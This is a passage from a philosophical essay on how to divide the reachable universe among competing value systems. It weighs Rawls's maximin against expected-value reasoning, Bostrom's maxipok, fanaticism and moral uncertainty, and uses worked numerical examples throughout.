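The cosmic choice also needs a counterpart to the parties' ignorance, so we can imagine a chooser who does not know which value system is theirs. Real people mostly do know, so this is a device for fairness, like the original position. It makes the chooser consider an arrangement from the position of every group that would have to live under it, including groups the chooser dislikes.

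Alternatively, the chooser may know exactly what they believe but not whether it is correct. This kind of ignorance is real. A chooser behind the veil risks having their own convictions go unrealised, whereas a morally uncertain chooser risks the world losing what was actually worth having, perhaps while their own convictions prevail everywhere.

People also don't know what their descendants will believe. Rawls imagined a father who has to justify his choice of principles to his son. Rawls held that people who choose for others should protect the things those others will want whatever else they come to want, and that equal liberty is one of those things. Someone who secures the whole reachable universe for their present values is betting that people born millions of years later will agree with them.

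### A hundred value systems

Suppose 100 value systems have a claim on the future. Under winner-takes-all, one gets everything and the other 99 get nothing. Under equal shares, each gets 1%. The table shows how good each result would be by the chooser's values, on a scale from 0, where those values achieve nothing, to 100, where they achieve the most they could.

| | The chooser's system would win the contest | The chooser's system would lose it |
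|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all** | 100 | 0 |
| **Equal shares, if 1% nearly satisfies the system** | 99 | 99 |
| **Equal shares, if the system is linear** | 1 | 1 |

All three conditions hold for a value system that a 1% share nearly satisfies. The chooser doesn't know which system is theirs or which would win, so they have no usable probabilities. Equal shares guarantee them 99 units, so they could gain at most one more. Letting the winner take everything might leave them with nothing they care about, for ever. Maximin therefore selects equal shares, and expected value agrees unless the chooser's system has more than a 99% chance of winning. The case for sharing is stronger because the chooser hardly needs maximin, which is a disputed rule.

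For the linear system, maximin still favours equal shares, since 1 is more than 0, but the forgone gain is now 99. Equal shares and gambling have the same expected value if every system has the same chance of winning, and gambling has the higher expected value for any system with a better chance than that.

Defenders of exclusion can fairly object that they never proposed a contest for everything, only leaving out one disputed system and letting the rest share. In the same example, this leaves 99 systems and raises each one's share from 1% to about 1.01%. Suppose that a share *s* of all resources yields a value of 100*s*/(*s* + 0.0001), which is about 99 when *s* is 1%. Each remaining system then gains about a hundredth of a unit of value, while the excluded system loses all 99. A chooser who is equally likely to hold any of the 100 views has one chance in 100 of that loss and 99 chances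 in 100 of that gain, so the expected loss is about a hundred times the expected gain. If all the systems are linear, the others' total gain exactly equals the excluded system's loss.

Moral uncertainty is a further reason to include many participants. Forethought points out that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented among them. If 100 value systems are equally credible and one of them is correct, dividing the future among *n* of them has an *n*% chance of including the correct one. But nobody thinks all value systems are equally credible, and leaving out one with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct would barely reduce the probability of including the correct one.

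### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's example, most people have fairly common-sense values, and a good human civilisation of modest size would achieve most of what they want. A smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the most total well-being. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group then gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Trade could produce this result even if one group began with far less power than the other.

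The utilitarians lose very little by leaving the Milky Way to the majority for its utopia. Bostrom's lower estimate of future life-years implies about 10^19 stars in the reachable universe, and the Milky Way has roughly 10^11. A linear view that gives up the galaxy therefore loses about one hundred-millionth of its possible value. A hundred easily satisfied groups could each have a galaxy of that size and together take up about a millionth of the total. This is why Forethought favours giving easily satisfied views small shares.

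The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) develops a similar arrangement. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying the weekend, from "exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values get the resources near the Earth, and exotic values get the distant galaxies. In the essay's small model, each side values all of its preferred resources at 100 and all of the other kind at 1. Splitting both kinds evenly gives each side 50.5, whereas giving each side the kind it prefers yields 100 each. A side that took everything would get only 101, so on these numbers the condition on gains holds almost perfectly. If the loser of a fight got nothing, a side would need about a 99% chance of winning for fighting to have a higher expected value than dividing the resources by preference.

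The essay also applies the division to one person's doubts. "My Favorite Theory" tells people to follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. Someone with 51% confidence in exotic values and 49% in mundane ones would give exotic values everything. In the example with 100 systems, the favourite might have a credibility of only 2%, so someone following this rule could give it the whole universe while thinking it 98% likely that they had chosen wrongly. Bargaining between the theories would avoid this. *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance that such a division will happen at only about 5%, but that doesn't show the division would be a bad arrangement.

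In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a related argument about cooperation among the developers of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of that discussion, he thought an equitable outcome might be easier to agree on than people expect, because extra resources benefit people less and less. He also favoured starting to collaborate early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. This is a real but temporary version of the veil of ignorance. However, the summary notes that returns may diminish more slowly in future, if resources can buy extra years of life instead of entertainments that nobody has time for. It also notes that an early agreement is hard to reach because people do not yet see the project as important.

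Under Bostrom's "common good principle", superintelligence should serve all of humanity and "widely shared ethical ideals". This is narrower than including every value system, because it would give the shrine-builders a share in the benefits as human beings without necessarily giving their movement any galaxies to build on. A reader who replied to *Superintelligence 28* doubted that even this narrower commitment would last, since everyone can endorse the principle beforehand, but whoever gains an advantage will probably not want to share it.

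### Utopias that are intolerable to one another

All of these divisions work best if each group cares mainly about its own territory. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias are worse than nothing by other people's standards. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another thinks that living in an environment wholly managed by AI would be torture for everyone in it. The commenter thought that no division of the universe could satisfy both.

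The essay's author replied that such conflicts are possible but rare among the values people actually hold. Those most troubled by suffering in nature usually care about its scale, so they should care far more about what happens in distant galaxies than about what happens on Earth. The author conceded that sacred sites are a harder case. Some people long for a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, but clearing the site would mean demolishing the Al-Aqsa Mosque, whose loss many others would grieve.

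The reply is convincing for people who want a particular place, but much less so for people who object to suffering wherever it occurs, because giving them distant galaxies does nothing about the suffering in everyone else's. They could still use their galaxies to bargain, though. Forethought suggests that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could greatly improve it through trade, provided that the others have to give up little. Excluding that minority would take away the resources it needs to trade.

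The example of the hundred systems shows how much intolerable behaviour a cautious chooser should accept. Suppose that 1% of resources nearly satisfies each system, but that one system would use its share in a way that reduces the value each of the other 99 receives by *h* units. Inclusion gives the offending system 99 units and each of the others 99 − *h*. Exclusion gives the offending system 0 and each of the others slightly more than 99. For a chooser who might hold any of these views, the worst outcome is 99 − *h* under inclusion and 0 under exclusion, so maximin favours inclusion as long as *h* is less than 99. Expected value, with an equal chance of holding each view, favours exclusion once *h* exceeds about 1, because the other 99 systems' combined losses under inclusion are then greater than the offending system's loss under exclusion.

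Maximin is far more tolerant than averaging here. If everyone else finds the shrines an eyesore and being rid of them is worth 5 units, a chooser who averages will exclude the builders, while one who follows maximin will let them build. Rawls distrusted the principle of utility for the same reason. The example assumes that losses to different value systems are comparable, which many philosophers would dispute. The case for inclusion also has a limit, because if *h* is 200, inclusion leaves the other systems at −101 and maximin favours exclusion.

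### How far to trust a verdict of abhorrence

Much then depends on whether people can tell which systems would do such harm. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argued that our society is probably committing some grave and large-scale wrong without knowing it. Part of the argument is that nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to make no such mistake.

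The rest of the argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about the moral standing of animals or fetuses, about prisons, about world poverty or about its duties to future people. If it is 95% sure of being right on each of 15 independent questions, the probability that it is right on all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Williams considered these figures conservative, since a full list would be longer and some of the mistakes are much more likely than 5%.

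The same arithmetic applies to exclusion. If people exclude 15 value systems and are 95% sure in each case that the system is abhorrent, there is a 54% chance that they have wrongly excluded at least one, assuming the errors are independent. This is a reason not to be complacent about a long list of exclusions, but it doesn't show that any particular exclusion is a mistake. Including all 15 would admit, on average, about 14 abhorrent systems and less than one that isn't abhorrent. In the base table, the 5% doubt would have to more than double before inclusion had the higher expected value.

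Even people who are open to evidence can misjudge which groups are too dangerous to tolerate. Rawls recalls that Locke and Rousseau, who both defended limited toleration, thought that people such as Catholics and atheists could not be relied on to observe the bonds of civil society. He presumed that more experience would have changed their minds. Forethought adds that if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. Revulsion is then weaker evidence against a value system than it feels. This doesn't mean that strangeness counts in a system's favour, because there are vastly more strange views than correct ones.

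Williams recommended faster moral and scientific progress, and institutions that people can change when they discover a mistake. He did not recommend simply playing safe, because on many questions a society can err badly in either direction. It might, for example, fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants. He warned against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments on the matter. The same criticism would apply to permanently excluding a value system or permanently granting it galaxies, so the argument does not support an irrevocable share.

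### Tolerating the intolerant

Rawls thought toleration had limits. He held that a sect that would suppress other faiths if it could has no right to complain when others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But he denied that this alone entitles others to suppress the sect. They may restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Wanting to increase everyone else's freedom is not enough, just as wanting slightly larger shares would not justify taking the shrine-builders' galaxies.

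Rawls also set a high standard of proof. The evidence must be of a kind everyone can accept, and the danger to public order must be reasonably certain or imminent. He contrasted this with Aquinas, who justified executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money, a premise that common experience could not test. Gardiner's precautionary principle needs only a realistic threat. Many disputed value systems would count as threats under Gardiner's principle but not under Rawls's standard, so a defender of inclusion who follows Rawls puts the burden of proof on those who want to exclude.

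That allocation suits a society that can watch an intolerant sect and respond if it becomes dangerous. It also relies on Rawls's expectation that people who benefit from just institutions become attached to them over time, so that an intolerant sect would tend to lose its intolerance. He acknowledged that a sect might start too strong or grow too fast for this to happen, and he called that a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve. A group with sole control of distant galaxies might never live under anyone else's institutions, and its values could be locked in before it became more tolerant.

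If galaxies are easier to defend than to capture, distance might protect the group's neighbours, but it would not protect the beings the group created inside its own territory. In the society that Rawls describes, religious associations may run their own affairs only if their members have a real choice about whether to stay, and citizens may force the intolerant to respect the liberty of others. Applied to the cosmos, these rules would limit how a group could use its share. A movement that wanted galaxies full of conscious servants could claim, at most, a share in which the servants were free to leave.

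## The view that the stakes are too large for maximin

The cautious cases for exclusion and for inclusion both rely on maximin but differ in which worst outcome they seek to avoid. Other critics reject maximin whichever option it selects. They argue that when a choice could create or destroy value on the scale of galaxies, the decision should take into account how likely the outcomes are and how good the better ones would be.

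### Harsanyi's two jobs

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there because it starts the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Under maximin, she should therefore take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she would prefer Chicago.

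Suppose she values death at 0, the dull job at 99 and the good job at 100. The Chicago job has the higher expected value if the chance of a crash is below 1%. If the chance is one in a million, the risk lowers the expected value by a ten-thousandth of a unit, while the better job adds one unit. Harsanyi added that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

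Harsanyi argued that maximin violates a requirement called continuity. If the good job is better than the dull one and the dull one is better than death, a small enough risk of death should be worth taking to get the good job. Maximin allows no such risk. Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought it did so only when it picked an option whose expected value was as high as any other's, or nearly as high. When maximin clearly conflicts with maximizing expected value, he held, maximizing expected value always leads to the better decision.

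Rawls warned in *A Theory of Justice* that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory presumably is. Harsanyi replied that this is a fair defence of a theory's details but not of its most basic principle.

### Whether the examples reach Rawls's cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls by pointing out that a rule can be irrational in many circumstances but not all. It adds that maximin is an especially poor rule when people have later chances to recoup their losses, which the parties in the original position do not.

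The general point is correct. Harsanyi's traveller meets one of Rawls's three conditions for maximin, since death is an outcome she can hardly accept. She fails the other two, because she knows that a crash is very unlikely and she cares a good deal about the better job. Rawls never recommended maximin for such a case, so he could agree with Harsanyi about the jobs, the street and the bridge.

The point about recouping losses is less convincing, because a passenger who dies in a plane crash can't recoup anything either. Her choice to fly may be as irrevocable for her as a division of the galaxies would be for everyone, yet it's still reasonable. Lock-in therefore gives people a reason to choose carefully, but not to ignore probabilities they have.

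The size of a decision isn't a reason to change moral principles either. Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Rawls's principle for distributing goods gives priority to the worst off, so Harsanyi argued that it would require giving the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's decisions about patients. Harsanyi replied that a country allocating medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor. He asked how many people a situation would have to involve before different moral principles applied.

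Rawls was defending a standard of fair distribution, which he described in the same paper as "very different" from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. His answer therefore doesn't defend the decision rule. But Harsanyi's question is a good one for anyone who thinks the cosmic choice calls for maximin because it is so large. If maximin is wrong for one galaxy, they would have to use Rawls's conditions to explain why it becomes right for a billion.

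Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that the two men disagree mainly about continuity. A follower of Rawls can reject continuity by drawing a line below which outcomes are so bad that no gain above the line justifies any extra risk of falling below it. The condition on gains then becomes superfluous, since even enormous gains wouldn't justify the risk. Daskal doubts that such lines are common. Someone might refuse a headache remedy that could well ruin her hopes of becoming a philosopher or a trombonist. But if the risk is small enough, taking the remedy makes sense, as people who take ibuprofen seem to accept. He concludes that rejecting continuity doesn't rescue Rawls's principle about inequalities of wealth, though it may support part of his principle of equal liberty.

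Defenders of maximin therefore face an awkward choice in the cosmic case. Those who claim that no gain can outweigh extreme suffering reject continuity, and they would have to deny a group any share because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that the group is cruel. Those who accept continuity avoid that result but need the condition on gains to hold, and in the base table the possible gain from inclusion is 990 units.

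### Extinction under every option

Bostrom's objection that maximin leads to implausible choices, because extinction remains possible under every option, most weakens the case for inclusion. In the example of the hundred value systems, equal shares guaranteed 99 units to a system that a 1% share nearly satisfies, while letting the winner take everything yielded either 100 or 0. If humanity might also die out before anyone settles another star, and that outcome is worth 0, then both arrangements have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin no longer favours sharing. If negotiating the shares would also be tedious, extinction might be worth −1 under sharing, because people would have spent their last years negotiating. Maximin would then favour letting the winner take everything.

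Gardiner's demand for realism excludes some of the stranger extinction scenarios, but it can't plausibly exclude every way humanity could end. Bostrom cites an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophes, in which the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by the end of this century. The respondents' views may not be representative, but a standard of realism strict enough to exclude a risk that high would also exclude many of the threats that precautionary principles are meant to address.

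A better reply is that nobody will divide the galaxies if humanity dies out first, so people should compare the options on the assumption that it survives. That restores the 99 and the case for sharing. But this reply works only if the choice doesn't affect the chance of survival, and it might. A group that expects to lose everything might go to war with weapons that could kill everyone.

Bostrom's objection is less of a threat to the case for exclusion, because defenders of exclusion fear something worse than extinction. If we add extinction to the base table at a value of 0, the worst outcome of exclusion falls from 10 to 0, but the worst outcome of inclusion is still −100, so maximin still favours exclusion. Bostrom mentioned in a note that, on some theories of value, some conditions are much worse than death, but he didn't explore them. His objection would apply fully to exclusion only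 if a fate that bad were still possible after people had excluded the disputed system.

### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's alternative to maximin is maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it only as a rule of thumb, for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. His reason is the amount of value at stake. He estimated that at least 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never left the Earth, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

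Maxipok uses probabilities, so a remote danger counts for less than a likely one, but it treats every outcome as either a success or a failure. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include futures that permanently achieve only a small part of the value they could have had. In the base table, wrongful exclusion achieves only 1% of the possible value. If that counts as a small part, wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion are both existential catastrophes. If *p* is the chance that the disputed value system is right, inclusion then has an OK outcome with probability *p* and exclusion with probability 1 − *p*. Maxipok therefore favours inclusion only when *p* is above 50%, whereas expected value favours it above 10%. When *p* is 30%, maxipok favours exclusion, although inclusion has an expected value of 230 and exclusion only 10.

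In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to maxipok for a similar reason. In their example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But the world government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving civilisation without the world government is worth 100, the choice looks like this.

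| | Terrorists would kill everyone (1%) | They would not (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World government** | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **No world government** | 0 | 100 | 99 |

Maxipok recommends the world government, although its expected value is lower by 4. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this result as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Here the existential impact is a gain of 1, because the chance of surviving to a future worth 100 rises by one percentage point, and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

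Maximin also selects the world government, since 95 is better than 0, and it does even worse in variations on the example. If the risk of extinction were one in a billion, maximin would still give up 5% of the future's value to remove it. If the government would destroy 99% of the future's value, maximin would still choose it, because 1 is better than 0. Maxipok would probably not, because a loss that large and permanent would itself be an existential catastrophe. In the original example, expected value favors the world government only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5%.

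Bostrom has a partial defence. He said the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. If so, a world government that began 5% worse might not stay that way, and a value system that began with mistaken views might correct them. Whether to include that value system would then matter much less.

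MacAskill and Assadi are less optimistic about the future. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. Resources may also be divided among groups with different values, and the future's value could then fall anywhere from almost nothing to the best possible, depending on who owns what. They think each group may be able to hold its territory indefinitely, since star systems could be easier to defend than to attack.

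Suppose that only one group would create anything of value, that value is proportional to its resources, and that it is due to receive 30% of them. With a 1% risk of extinction, the future has an expected value of 29.7 out of 100. Eliminating the risk would raise this to 30, whereas increasing the group's share to 31% would bring it to about 30.7. An extra percentage point of resources is therefore worth more than three times as much as an extra percentage point of survival probability. The calculation assumes that people can tell which group deserves the extra point. Giving it to a group that creates suffering would make the future worse, possibly worse than extinction.

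A reader of the summary objected that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they can't agree whether to slow down AI development or press on. The same doubt applies to sharing the future among value systems, because giving a hostile group a share might pacify it or arm it. But this doubt isn't a reason to prefer maximin, because ignoring the probabilities doesn't help anyone predict the group's behaviour.

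### Forgone value on both sides

Excluding some values may forgo good, but including them also forgoes whatever value others would have created with the same galaxies. People who count only the first loss may conclude that vast stakes favour inclusion.

Suppose a galaxy yields 1 unit of value if it goes to uses that everyone agrees are moderately good. Giving it to a disputed value system would yield 10 units if that system is right and nothing if it is mistaken, for example if it fills the galaxy with pointless shrines. If the system has probability *p* of being right, giving it the galaxy yields 10*p* units on average, which is better than the agreed uses if *p* is above 10%. If the agreed uses would yield 8 units instead of 1, *p* must be above 80%, even though the disputed system is no worse than before. If they yield 1 unit but the disputed system would do 5 units of harm when mistaken,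 *p* must be above 40%.

If value is proportional to resources, none of these thresholds depends on the number of galaxies, because having a billion galaxies instead of one makes the possible gains and losses both a billion times larger. Larger stakes make it worse to follow a poor decision rule, but they don't by themselves favour inclusion or exclusion. Someone who argues that a group should get a share because it might create trillions of happy people also has to consider how many happy people others would have created with the same resources.

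Disputed value systems also compete with one another. If the value each assigns to resources grows linearly, and each would create the same value with a galaxy if it were right, maximizing expected value means giving every galaxy to the system most likely to be right, even if its chance is 2% and the next most likely has 1.9%. So giving up maximin may lead back to the winner-takes-all outcome that the cautious case for inclusion was meant to prevent. Dividing the resources has a higher expected value if the systems are easily satisfied, or if groups that expect to receive nothing would fight.

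### Tiny chances of enormous value

Maximizing expected value also seems absurd if value has no ceiling, because a large enough prize can then make up for any probability, however small. If *N* replaces the 1,000 in the base table, inclusion has the higher expected value when *p* exceeds 110/(*N* + 100). A system with one chance in a billion of being right then qualifies for inclusion once *N* is above about 110 billion. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous value decide everything. It would reward the groups that make the most extravagant claims, since any group can easily promise a larger paradise.

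Most people resist such gambles. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, with very little suffering among other beings. Their own common-sense intuition is that no better future is good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Maximizing expected value would mean taking the gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as good as this one.

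MacAskill and Assadi find the same problem in comparisons between moral theories. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to a theory on which the best use of resources is worth 1,000, 1% to a theory on which it is worth 100,000, and 0.1% to a theory on which it is worth 10 million. These theories add 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the expected value, so the least credible one contributes the most. If the pattern continues, the total grows without limit. They take this as a sign that such ways of comparing theories give too much weight to theories on which the possible benefits are extreme.

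It's harder to say where the reasoning goes wrong. A chooser might reasonably accept a 1% reduction in the chance of a good future if that future became a thousand times better. But a chooser who starts with a certain good future and makes a thousand such trades is left with a 0.99^1000 chance, or about one in 23,000, of an unimaginably better one. To avoid this, the chooser has to refuse some trade that reduces the chance by only 1%, however much better the future it offers. Bostrom acknowledged that how to treat extremely small chances is an unresolved problem for theories that add up value across lives.

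One way out is to hold that value approaches a ceiling, so that no prize can be large enough. Another is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. This would rule out a single far-fetched claim to a share, but it works badly when there are many. If a thousand value systems each have one chance in ten thousand of being the only correct one, someone who ignores them all ignores a 10% chance that one of them is correct.

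People can also object that a group claiming one chance in a billion of creating a trillion units of good may have a similar chance of creating a trillion units of harm, so the two would roughly cancel out. Extravagant promises would then have no automatic advantage. But even a slight difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by a trillion, could still decide the matter, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely.

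Fanaticism is therefore a serious problem for unrestricted expected value, but it isn't a reason to return to maximin, which has a worse version of the same fault. For outcomes of a fixed size, expected value gives a danger less weight as its probability falls, so the traveller boards the plane once a crash is unlikely enough. Maximin would keep her in New York even if the chance of a crash were one in a trillion. Gardiner's demand for realism would let her fly, but only by ignoring remote possibilities, and someone who follows expected value can ignore them too.

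Many disputes over inclusion needn't involve such remote chances. The threshold in the base table is 10%, and someone who could tell whether *p* was above or below it would have little reason to use maximin and wouldn't need to accept fanaticism.

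## Whether the probabilities can be used

Nobody can know to the nearest percentage point the probability *p* that a disputed value system is right. In the base table, people need to know only whether *p* is above the 10% threshold, so Rawls's condition on probabilities holds only if they have no good grounds for judging whether it is.

Besides whether a group's values are right, people would have to judge two things that the table leaves out. The first is what the group would do with its share. In the table, a group with the right values does great good, but its members might be incompetent or change their minds. The second is whether an agreement would bind the group. In the table, nothing restrains a group with abhorrent values, but an agreement might.

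### Numbers, ranges and nothing

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, which is why many writers speak of Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds a middle case, bounded uncertainty. Regulators might know that the probability of some outcome is between 10% and 20%, but nothing more about it. A range from 1.99% to 2% is practically a known risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is hardly better than ignorance.

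Milton Friedman and other economists denied that the distinction is valid, arguing that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Harsanyi used a similar idea against Rawls. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate doesn't. Refusing both would be irrational, and choosing the first implies that you give the candidate at least an even chance. Likewise, anyone who maximises expected value and excludes the system in the base table implicitly puts *p* at 10% or less. Harsanyi added that people who follow maximin also use probabilities implicitly, since they act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so.

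Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from people's choices, but he argues that this doesn't show that people never face uncertainty. We can also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, and the dogs may still face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing blue wins $1,000 and drawing green loses $1,000. If someone agrees to draw, we still don't know how many of the balls are blue.

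Sunstein's reply seems right, because Harsanyi's argument shows at most that a consistent chooser will act as if *p* had some value. But Rawls's condition is about whether the chooser has any good reason for that value.

Sunstein also thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. Many of his examples, such as food safety and air pollution, involve repeated cases that regulators can use to estimate that range. There are no earlier cases of dividing the cosmos, but people still know more about some parts of the problem than others.

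### Evidence about conduct and agreements

The most ordinary kind of evidence is about what the holders would do. People can read a group's doctrines and look at how it has treated those in its power, and for the next few years this might even be enough to estimate a probability. But a share could last for billions of years. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) collects evidence on how quickly forecasts get worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic experts for 20 years, found that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out. Even population projections and climate models rarely extend beyond about a century. The paper also draws on Karl Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth, since anyone who could would already have the knowledge.

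Lock-in makes conduct somewhat easier to predict. If a group could fix its values permanently, what it wants now would be a better guide to what it will want in a million years. But a group with fixed aims can still discover new ways to pursue them. The shrine-builders might start by building in stone and later decide that creating conscious worshippers honours their founder better. So the evidence about conduct probably supports a wide range of probabilities.

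Rawls's theory offers no evidence on whether an agreement would bind such a group, because he assumed that the parties could rely on one another to comply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). History contains many treaties, but the states that signed them could usually watch one another, which groups in distant galaxies might be unable to do. Forethought's expectation that AI could make contracts unbreakable is also insecure, because it is a forecast about technology. But engineers could test a method of enforcement before anyone handed over a galaxy, and their results might narrow the range considerably.

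A narrower range here would matter because a binding agreement lowers the threshold for *p*. Suppose the agreement forbids cruelty and threats, and an abhorrent system that keeps to it has a value of 0 instead of −100. If *b* is the probability that the agreement binds, inclusion has an expected value of 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). The threshold for *p* is 10% when *b* is zero, about 5.7% when *b* is 50%, and about 2% when *b* is 90%. People who could agree only that *p* is at least 5% would still have reason to include the system if they knew *b* was above about 58%.

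Evidence on whether the values are right is harder to find, because no event settles a moral question as an election settles a bet. Rawls held that probability judgments need an objective basis to guide a rational decision. They need not rest on frequencies, but the evidence should help people estimate the strength of the tendencies that affect the outcome. Such evidence exists for conduct and enforcement but not for *p*, since no tendencies in the world make a moral view more or less likely to be correct.

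### Equal probabilities under ignorance

Harsanyi thought people could assign probabilities even without evidence. By the principle of insufficient reason, someone who has no grounds for thinking one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. In Laplace's example, two urns hold different proportions of black and red balls, and a person who doesn't know which urn is in front of them should begin by giving each an even chance.

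In Harsanyi's version of the original position, a chooser assumes a 1/*n* chance of occupying each of the *n* places in a society. The expected value of joining a society is then its average well-being. A society whose three members have 10, 20 and 60 units is worth 30 to the chooser, and one whose members each have 25 is worth 25. Harsanyi's chooser therefore prefers the unequal society, whereas a chooser following maximin would pick the equal one.

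If the same rule applied to moral views, the condition on probabilities could never hold, because the rule would assign probabilities even when we didn't know them. In the base table, *p* would be 50% and inclusion would have an expected value of 450.

The standard objection is that the number depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. Suppose the chooser starts with two moral views, the disputed system's own and one that condemns the system because it causes suffering. Each gets a probability of one half. The chooser then thinks of a third view, which condemns the system because it violates rights. Each view now gets one third, and the expected value of inclusion falls to about 267, although the chooser has learned nothing about the system.

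| Moral views the chooser distinguishes | Probability that the system is right | Expected value of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One in favour, one against | 1/2 | 450 |
| One in favour, two against | 1/3 | about 267 |
| Two in favour, one against | 2/3 | about 633 |
| One in favour, ten against | 1/11 | 0 |

Exclusion wins in the last row, with 10 against 0. A critic could therefore get the system excluded by listing enough different reasons to condemn it, and a supporter could prevent this by distinguishing several versions of its doctrine.

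Rawls noted that the rule of assigning equal chances applies to possibilities "identified in some natural way". Harsanyi's original position meets this condition by counting people. He could also justify equal chances morally, as giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Neither defence works for moral views. Nobody knows how to count them, and if each one got equal weight, a movement could double its influence by splitting into two denominations. The example of a hundred value systems has the same weakness, because its one chance in 100 is justified only if the list of systems is.

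*Axiological Cluelessness* applies the rule directly to value, arguing that if we are wholly ignorant of how the distant future will go, we should think it equally likely to be good or bad, with possible values spread symmetrically around zero. The future's expected value then falls from 10^28 or more to zero. If people reasoned this way about a share of the cosmos, inclusion would be worth 0 rather than 450. But they would have to treat exclusion the same way, since they are just as ignorant of what everyone else would do with the galaxies.

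Rawls assumed that the parties in the original position would disregard probabilities that rested on this principle alone. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral rather than technical. Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi used equal ones to model an ideal of impersonality. If so, Rawls made the parties ignorant for moral reasons, and their ignorance is no evidence that real people deciding about galaxies would be equally ignorant.

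### Degrees of belief in moral views

Someone who rejects equal probabilities can still assign unequal ones. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty often assign different degrees of belief to different moral theories, as in the earlier examples where someone gave one theory 10% and another 1%. These numbers represent how convincing a person finds each theory after considering the arguments, their own intuitions and the disagreement among thoughtful people.

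There are good reasons for the practice. Almost nobody thinks suffering is as likely to be good as bad, and a chooser who ignored such differences in likelihood would discard information. Rawls thought there was a strong case for using common-sense hunches systematically when estimating probabilities, although he wanted them to have some basis in known facts.

The weak point in using the probabilities is their precision. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess*, asks whether we must always be able to call one outcome more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, and argues against the view that beliefs should always be precise. The alternative is to represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities. Someone might be sure that 1% is too low a probability for total utilitarianism and 70% too high, yet have no reason to prefer 12% to 18%. On this view, more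 thought wouldn't reveal a correct number within the range, because the evidence doesn't single one out.

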